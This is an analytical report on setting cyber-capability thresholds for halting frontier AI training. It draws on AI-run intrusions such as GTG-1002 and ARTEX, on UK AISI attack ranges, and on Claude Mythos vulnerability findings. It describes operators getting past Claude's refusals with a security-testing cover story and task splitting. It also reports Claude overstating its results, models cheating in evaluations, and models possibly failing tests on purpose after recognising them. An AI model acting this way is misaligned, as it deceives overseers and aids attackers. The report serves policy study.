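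The DARPA results are stronger evidence that the models added something to fuzzing, because the finalists found 22 flaws that a much larger fuzzing effort had missed. The results may also make fuzzing look better than it would on mature software. The organisers made many of the flaws in Wireshark and two other projects easy to find, because they wanted to test patching there. The planted flaws were also new, whereas a popular open-source project has usually been through years of fuzzing that removed the easy bugs. AFL found plenty of bugs in SQLite in 2015, but Google Project Zero thinks it has since reached a saturation point there. A model that finds a few more flaws in such a project may add more to fuzzing than one that finds dozens in code nobody has fuzzed.

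The sceptic's case was reasonable for the systems of 2024, but it was already weaker by the DARPA final. Models have improved since, and Zhang and colleagues describe a jump in ability in early 2026, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Repackaging existing tools can also be dangerous. Setting up a fuzzer or choosing the right Metasploit module takes knowledge, so a model that does this for a novice gives them an ability they didn't have, even if every tool it uses is ten years old.

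### "Net new" compared with what?

In comparing frontier AI with existing tools, which it calls the "net new" test, OpenAI considers whether someone without frontier AI could already cause the harm "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". This qualification matters a great deal in cybersecurity because skilled people have always found zero-days. In 2021, an expert breaking into one ferry company through an unknown flaw would not have been new, but a teenager doing the same to a thousand companies in a weekend would have been.

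OpenAI applies the test to cybersecurity as a whole, but doesn't clearly apply it to individual models. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons explicitly defines a model's help relative to the tools of 2021, but neither of its cyber thresholds includes a year. On a literal reading, a model would cross the Critical cyber threshold even if a free program could do the same things.

The choice of baseline can determine whether training must halt. Suppose a rule requires a halt if a model finds at least ten more flaws than the baseline, and a new model finds 56 of DARPA's 63 planted flaws, including every flaw the older systems found. The rule then requires a halt only if the baseline found 46 or fewer. The fuzzing result can roughly represent the tools of 2021, because the basic technique predates 2021. The figure for the open-weight model is invented.

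| Baseline | Flaws found by the baseline | Extra flaws found by the new model | Must training halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fuzzing | 34 | 22 | Yes |
| The seven DARPA finalists combined | 54 | 2 | No |
| A recent open-weight model (invented) | 55 | 1 | No |

The new model is the same in every row. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, so a tester could reasonably argue that they are now existing tools. But those systems ran mostly on commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the baseline in OpenAI's test is what someone could do without frontier AI. The test doesn't specify whether a model that was at the frontier last year, and that anyone can now download, still counts as frontier AI.

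There is a good argument for using the newest baseline. If criminals can already download a model that finds 55 of the flaws, halting work on one that finds 56 protects hardly anyone and costs the developer a great deal. But if the baseline moves with every release, ten models in a row could each find two more flaws than the last, adding twenty in total without triggering a halt.

A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, avoids this. It makes most sense for a treaty that binds every developer, because the treaty could also stop the next open-weight model. A company acting alone can't stop that model, but it could still use the 2021 baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, and the newest baseline to estimate how much its own halt would achieve.

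## GTG-1002 and the AI-run intrusions of 2025

Attackers also combine language models with older hacking tools. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's Claude models to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic, which noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, calls the group GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

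The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, but gave no exact number and named no victims.

### Who did what

The group used Claude Code, a programming tool that lets the model run commands as well as write code. The operators built a framework around it that split each attack into small technical jobs for separate copies of Claude, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. This got them past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, until the sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as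 it found them and notified affected organisations.

The operators did most of their work when the attack was about to escalate. The times below come from two examples in Anthropic's report.

| Stage | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and looked for weak points, on several targets at once | Started the work |
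| Breaking in | Found a vulnerability, wrote and tested an exploit, then used it (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
| Moving deeper | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and approved access to the most sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Copied data and sorted it by intelligence value (2–6 hours) | Approved the final selection (5–20 minutes) |

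Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases the estimate on the speed and number of requests and on patterns of activity, but hasn't published the calculation. At the peak there were thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for people typing commands. Anthropic first wrote "thousands per second" in its web summary and corrected this the next day.

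The percentage measures effort, not control. An operator who spends ten minutes approving an attack after Claude has worked for four hours contributes 4% of the time but still decides whether the attack happens. Anthropic counts perhaps four to six such decisions in each hacking campaign. GTG-1002's campaign therefore resembles one in which a gang leader approves each step with a click more than it resembles an autonomous attack.

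### What held the operation back

Claude often overstated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Part of the obstacle looks temporary, because an ordinary program can test whether a password works, much as XBOW used a browser to check its system's findings. Judging whether a stolen document is really secret is harder to automate.

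The group relied overwhelmingly on free, publicly available tools, including network scanners and password crackers. The code it wrote mainly connected those tools to Claude. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the vulnerabilities the group exploited were zero-days.

This fits the sceptic's view that models repackage what hackers already had. The group gained labour. Claude ran the tools against many targets at once and kept notes that let the operators resume an attack days later. Anthropic compares this to the work of entire teams of experienced hackers. But a state intelligence service already employs such teams, so we can learn little from the case about what a model does for someone who has none.

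### What less skilled attackers gained

Anthropic had published a case closer to that question three months earlier. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for weaknesses and helped with the break-ins. It then analysed the victims' finances, suggested how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, but Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

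This case is better evidence that AI lets a competent criminal work on the scale of a gang than that it makes beginners competent. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that a single sophisticated attacker could now do what might once have taken a team of them, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as having "limited technical skills", but Anthropic didn't describe the attacker that way. It called the operation sophisticated, and the attacker had given Claude a written guide to preferred methods, which suggests some knowledge of hacking.

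The same Anthropic report has a clearer example of a beginner. A UK-based seller offered, for $400 to $1,200, ransomware that keeps a victim's files encrypted until the victim pays. Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't have written the encryption or the parts that evade security software without Claude.

This is good evidence that a model can help an unskilled person make a weapon. But novice uplift means extra damage, and Anthropic doesn't describe any attack in which a customer used the product. That the person was unskilled is also an inference, since someone able to write encryption code but unwilling to do so might use Claude in much the same way.

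### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Some security researchers complained that they couldn't check the GTG-1002 report. Security firms that expose a hacking group usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the group used, so that other defenders can look for them in their own records. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002 and didn't give its reasons for blaming China, though in August it had published the ransomware seller's web and email addresses. Anthropic doesn't explain in the report why it held these details back, though there can be good reasons to do so, such as protecting victims.

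Critics also pointed to Anthropic's self-interest. A report that Claude can do the work of a team of hackers advertises Claude, and Anthropic ends it by urging security teams to try AI for defence. But Anthropic also admits in the report that its safeguards failed against a simple cover story and that Claude made things up, which a company seeking only publicity would probably have left out.

Anthropic's report only partly answers these criticisms. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of the account. It also defends continuing to develop such models on the grounds that the abilities that help attackers are crucial to defenders. Its own investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the case. This defence addresses whether to release models and doesn't supply the missing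 evidence.

Anthropic's own account is still the main evidence for the details of GTG-1002, but other organisations have reported similar attacks, which makes the general pattern easier to believe.

### Official assessments in late 2026

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI tools were highly likely to give more states and criminals the means to break into systems. By autumn 2026, both the NCSC and the FBI were describing such attacks.

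Many of these attacks used ARTEX, a free tool that a GitHub user released in July 2026. Its creator said it was only for authorised security testing. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one, such as Claude or the Chinese model DeepSeek. ARTEX's agents then look for weaknesses, exploit them and steal data with little human input.

The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August and had sometimes gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The creator withdrew the tool in October, but copies still circulate.

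The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists some of the known cases. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The gang stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese espionage group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and broken into at least nine. Like GTG-1002, that group attacked many targets and got into few. CrowdStrike doesn't sell Claude, but it has a commercial interest in reporting attacks because it sells protection against hackers.

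In the largest case, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with China attacked customers of the software company ConnectWise in October. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream customer environments. But Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying "attempted authentication", meaning that the attackers tried to log in. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 environments where they succeeded, about 7% of those targeted.

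The NCSC saw a marked rise in attacks using AI tools from September 2026, some of which got into organisations' systems or disrupted their work, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. But in its annual review of 3 November, the agency reported that no AI use it had seen in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*.

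In its advice of 24 November, the NCSC said the attackers were looking for default or leaked passwords and badly configured services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. They weren't using zero-days, or even known flaws that victims had failed to patch. But the attacks had become faster and cheaper, and an attacker can now find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years.

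The two agencies' findings differ in emphasis but are consistent. Suppose the ferry company fixes its upload page but never changes the default password on a website for its suppliers. A criminal with ARTEX could find that website, guess the password and get in without understanding much of what the tool was doing. A well-run company would have changed the password. The official record therefore supports novice uplift much more than expert-level discovery.

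The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware against British infrastructure such as power stations and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

### What attacks can show about a threshold

A successful attack shows the minimum a model can do with the help it had. GTG-1002 shows that Claude could carry out most of an intrusion with people approving the main steps, but not whether it could have managed alone. Spies might insist on approving those steps even if the model didn't need their help, because a blunder would expose them.

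The failures are just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't explain why most of the 30 or so targets were apparently not breached. The targets may have had good defences, Claude may not have been capable enough, or Anthropic's bans may have cut the attempts short.

Attackers also have no particular reason to use the most capable model. The FBI found that ARTEX installations under attackers' control mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, because they were cheap and capable enough, and had no observable guardrails when the user presented the work as security testing. Halting frontier training wouldn't have prevented those attacks, since these models already existed, but it might have delayed the better models that attackers will use later.

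Real attacks can therefore lag far behind what the best models can do. In a UK government test, GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated hardened network in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. By contrast, many of the criminals in the NCSC's cases were trying default passwords. A regulator who looked only at attacks would greatly underestimate the models.

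The record of attacks is also incomplete. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, and no company sees the requests when attackers run downloaded models on their own computers. Some victims never notice an intrusion.

Still, attacks provide evidence of actual harm, which tests can't. Investigators can count stolen records and ransom payments. This helps with a condition like the Beijing clause, which depends on "serious financial losses". But real attacks have no control group. Nobody knows how many of the 90 South Korean organisations the gang would have broken into without ARTEX, so even a precise count of the damage doesn't show how much the model added to it.

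The bigger problem for a cyber trigger is that a company uncovers this kind of operation long after it finished training the model, when the model is already on sale to the public. In another case from August 2025, Anthropic found that a Chinese hacker had used Claude against Vietnamese targets for nine months, apparently getting into major telecommunications companies and government databases. A rule that waited for such an attack could halt work only on the model's successors.

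Jackson and colleagues want developers and governments to set thresholds before large-scale harm occurs. They propose using Bayesian networks to set them. These are diagrams of linked causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Evaluators can feed in different kinds of evidence and update the estimated risk as more arrives. While the next model is still in training, they could use a case like GTG-1002 to revise their estimate of how much damage to expect from it at a given test score, and the case wouldn't have to trigger a halt by itself.

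## The UK test of complete network attacks

Officials need a test they can run before real attacks happen if a cyber trigger is to work in advance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built one for end-to-end attacks. The test puts a model inside a simulated company network called The Last Ones and measures how far the model gets on its own.

### Inside the range

The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which include stealing passwords and taking programs apart to see how they work. In the ferry company's case, the attacker would already have got past the upload page and would now be trying to steal the passenger records.

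*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses AISI's data, groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. A model gets credit for each milestone it reaches, but completes the range only if it reaches the end of the chain. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

A simple program passes the model's commands to a computer loaded with standard hacking tools and returns the results. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

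The Last Ones is much easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no security staff or defensive software, and a model isn't penalised for setting off alerts. AISI also planted the vulnerabilities, so a route to the data always exists. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concludes only that a model that completes the test can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. That ability falls short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which refers to "hardened targets". It may be enough to breach the Beijing clause, which doesn't mention defences.

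### From one model to several

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps Mythos took across all ten, so its seven failures averaged about 18, not much more than Opus's average.

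AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos completed 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, which is built around industrial equipment and which no model had finished before. Both versions of Mythos had the same name, so a legal trigger would have to cover checkpoints as well as named products.

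AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 that summer, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the range once in ten attempts. About four months earlier, AISI had seen only one model complete it. By the time of the Kimi K3 test, four closed models had done so, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

### What three successes in ten mean

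Ten attempts are a small sample. A model that would succeed 30% of the time over a very long series could easily succeed once or five times in ten. A 95% confidence interval gives the true success rates that are reasonably consistent with a result. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For three successes in ten, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or roughly 11% to 60%.

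| Model | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

The newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded twice as often as the older one in the test, but if both had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time by Fisher's exact test. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is a further sign that it was better.

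Suppose a law requires training to halt once a model "can complete" The Last Ones, and a tester evaluates a model whose true success rate is 30%. The chance of at least one success is 30% with a single attempt, but about 83% with five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). The law therefore has to state the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

| Rule for a halt | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 60% |
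|---|---|---|---|
| Success in a single attempt | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| At least 1 success in 5 | 41% | 83% | 99% |
| At least 1 success in 10 | 65% | 97% | Over 99% |
| At least 5 successes in 10 | 0.2% | 15% | 83% |

The percentages in the table are the chances that each rule would halt training. The choice of rule depends on how attackers behave. A criminal who can keep trying needs only one success, and ten attempts at $85 each cost him $850. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the ferry company's staff, who would lock him out, but he could also try ten ferry companies once each.

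The rule also has to specify how to count attempts across checkpoints. If a developer tests ten checkpoints five times each, a model with a constant 2% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If any success triggered a halt, more frequent testing would make a halt more likely, which would give developers a reason to test less.

More attempts would fix much of this. Measuring a rate near 30% to within ten percentage points takes about 80 attempts, or roughly $6,900 at the Opus price, which is very little next to the cost of training a frontier model. But 80 attempts on the same network still show only how well the model attacks that network. AISI has few ranges, so it treats comparisons based on them as weaker evidence than those from its larger set of short tasks.

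### The cyber time horizon

Those short tasks each test one skill, such as breaking into a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. It uses a model's results across all the tasks to estimate the model's cyber time horizon, which is the time human experts need for tasks that the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

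In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over three years, the slower rate would multiply the horizon by about 23 and the faster rate by about 200. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, although AISI couldn't tell whether this was a lasting acceleration.

In November 2025, an official using Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon to predict when a model could do a 20-hour task would have needed to allow for just over six doublings, or about four years at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one. Mythos completed The Last Ones within six months. The comparison is a little unfair, because the horizon requires 80% reliability with a fortieth of the tokens, and Mythos succeeded in only three of ten attempts. But an official drafting a law would also have had trouble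 working out which measure mattered.

The token limit also affects the trend. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. For models released over the previous year, the higher limit also makes the trend about 60% steeper, which cuts the doubling time by more than a third. A forecast of when models will reach a threshold therefore depends partly on the token limit the evaluator chose.

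A threshold fixed years ahead can still be right, because if an autonomous attack on a weakly defended network is dangerous, it is dangerous whenever a model first manages it. But models may reach the threshold before the law takes effect, and they can improve a lot between tests. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 between twice-yearly tests. A regulator could require extra testing once a model's horizon reached half the dangerous task length, but if the trend held, this would give less than five months' warning.

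### Zero Energy and the problem of saturation

By May 2026, AISI could hardly measure the horizon of the best models, because its longest task took a human 12 hours and Mythos solved every task of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the token limit. Evaluators call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer shows which is better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gives saturation as one reason people underestimated Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 in developing exploits.

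AISI spent five months building a harder test, a range called Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for managing accounts in its corporate, management and research networks. Software detects attacks on individual machines, and AISI planted no route through the range. The model starts without a password and has to recover the scrambled form of the research network's administrator password.

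On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, not counting one that an infrastructure fault cut short. The Wilson interval extends down to 76% even for 12 out of 12, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is too consistent to be luck.

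Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Nobody was watching Zero Energy's simulated network for intruders, and AISI had turned off some of Windows' protection for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

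Another way to avoid saturation is to test models on real products. The security firm Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none in the hardest category and didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. It did better on the challenges Irregular had labelled "Hard" (39%) than on the "Medium" ones (30%). Like AISI with Zero Energy, Irregular had trouble predicting what a model would find difficult. This matters to anyone who wants to set a legal pass mark before seeing how models do.

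A saturated test can still serve as a trigger. Several models can now complete The Last Ones, but the test still works if the law requires a halt when a model completes it. It fails only if the law sets a higher threshold, such as an attack on a hardened network. A law could instead describe the ability and let a regulator replace the tests as models improve, although developers would then know less about what they had to avoid.

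### Would the results stand up as a legal trigger?

A regulator would have to defend a halt against a developer with a lot of money at stake. One difficulty is under-elicitation, or testing a model in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have seen them all fail. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold.

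This weakens Righetti's argument that a failed test is more informative than a passed one, at least when the tester has set a low budget. AISI responds by testing at several budgets and checking whether results are still improving at the highest. This approach is limited because success rates rise by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each further gain requires twice the budget of the last. A law could cap the budget at what a serious criminal group might spend, but the cap would need regular review because the same money buys more computation every year.

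Models can also recognise that they are in a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found signs of this in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. A model that recognised a cyber test could fail on purpose, although recognising the test isn't evidence that it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, doesn't establish that the model is reliable. This is less of a problem when a model passes a cyber test, because a model that takes over a network has the ability whether or not it knew the network was simulated.

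Cheating can make a pass misleading. AISI counts a model as cheating when it breaks a task's rules or goes outside the task's scope, for example by searching the internet for the solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that staff read the records of its published tests and that, as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated the results. A developer facing a halt would want to check those records itself. It could also object to errors in the test, such as the router fault in Zero Energy, which AISI plans to correct in the next version.

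AISI also relies on voluntary cooperation from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to test closed models with the safeguards switched off. It could report on the newer version of Mythos only because it had access to that checkpoint. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it didn't have full access to the models' written reasoning, which made cheating harder to study. If a poor result could halt training, a company would have good reason to offer less access or none.

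Open-weight models avoid this problem, but only after release, when it is too late to halt their training. For closed models, a law could require developers to give the regulator access, including to checkpoints during training, and treat a refusal as a failed test. The regulator would need secure computers to run the tests and enough skilled staff to finish them before the developer's next checkpoint was ready.

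## Claude Mythos and the value of AI to defenders

A model that can break into a simulated company can also help a real company find its own weaknesses before an attacker does. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, and gave it only to vetted organisations, mostly those that build or maintain important software. Anthropic then trained more capable successors rather than halting. Much of the evidence on what defenders would lose in a halt has come from this restricted release.

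### What Mythos could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, gives the fullest account. It reports that Mythos found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user asked it to. One of the exploits gives an attacker complete control of a FreeBSD file server without a password.

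The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked Mythos to find a vulnerability. Mythos read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files Mythos had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

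The biggest improvement over earlier models was in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment.

This is expert-level discovery, and Mythos showed some sign of helping novices too. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning, though engineers at an AI company are not typical novices.

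Anthropic didn't train Mythos specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at fixing flaws. A cyber trigger therefore can't easily stop the training that improves hacking without also stopping improvements in programming.

In May, Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) why it hadn't released Mythos to the public. It said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. It also expected other developers to build similar models soon, so it wanted to give defenders a head start.

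Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for doing this. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June, it announced about 150 more in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the successors Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which both made further gains in cybersecurity and were limited at launch to vetted organisations.

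### One flaw, from discovery to patch

The oldest flaw Carlini and colleagues describe was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug involved the way computers confirm that they have received data.

The sender numbers each byte. If some bytes go missing, the receiver can reply that it has bytes 1–10 and 15–20, and the sender then resends only the gap. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps, and Mythos found two mistakes in the code that updates it:

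- The code checked that the end of a confirmed range was valid, but didn't check the start.
- The code failed if a single confirmation closed the only gap on the list and also opened a new one.

The second mistake could cause a crash only if the confirmed range started both before the gap and after everything the receiver had confirmed so far, which would normally be impossible. But byte numbers wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion (2³²), and OpenBSD's method of comparing them works only for numbers less than half that distance apart. An attacker could use the missing check to send a starting number about 2³¹ away, which made both comparisons come out true. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crashed.

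An attacker could use this flaw to crash a machine repeatedly over the network, but not to take it over. Anthropic ran Mythos on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and the runs also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

After a discovery like this, people have to do most of the work. Reviewers reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it, and write a report for the software's maintainers. The maintainers write and release a patch, which every user then has to install. OpenBSD's maintainers had patched this flaw by the time Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, but maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos had found.

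### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed

Firefox is the clearest success. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that version 150 of the browser fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April, it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

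Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, so an attacker usually needs more than one flaw to take over a computer. These figures therefore don't mean that Mozilla closed 180 ways of doing so. Mozilla assumes that any high-severity flaw might be exploitable, and it generally spends its time finding and fixing more of them rather than writing exploits to see which ones an attacker could use.

Anthropic points out that Mozilla fixed less than a tenth as many bugs in Firefox 148, when it used Opus 4.6, as in Firefox 150. But by version 150, Mozilla had a better model and had also built a much better system for running the models, testing their findings and removing duplicates.

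By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. For open-source software, Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found and what maintainers have fixed. The May figures below for reports and patches come from Alan Coopersmith's mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

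| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to work through the existing reports. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, 94% of those they reviewed. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers, largely because it lacked the capacity to report more.

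The real backlog may be smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, so some of them will be false positives. It can also miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and maintainers have had little time to fix the most recently reported flaws.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" because so few flaws had been patched and Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic has since published more, but Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the records were inconsistent. One page listed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger listed 202.

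Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Mythos reported five flaws in the widely used program curl, but only one was a real vulnerability. Counting candidate flaws therefore greatly overstates the danger, but Garrity still considers such models very useful for finding flaws.

### Would a halt hurt defenders?

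If Anthropic had stopped training after Opus 4.6, the OpenBSD flaw might still be there, and an attacker could find it at any time. A halt doesn't remove flaws from existing software, which is the strongest reason to think it would harm defenders.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* adds that attackers have benefited from flaws being hard to find, because an attacker can spend months looking for one flaw while a defender has to worry about all of them. If models make flaws easy to find, defenders can find the same ones and fix them. Mozilla believes that Firefox has a finite number of flaws and that defenders can eventually find them all. On this view, stopping halfway would let attackers keep an advantage they were about to lose.

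Rivals would also keep working if only some developers stopped. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the general gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months, according to Barkha Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If American companies halted and Chinese ones didn't, attackers could soon download a model as capable as the best one available to American defenders.

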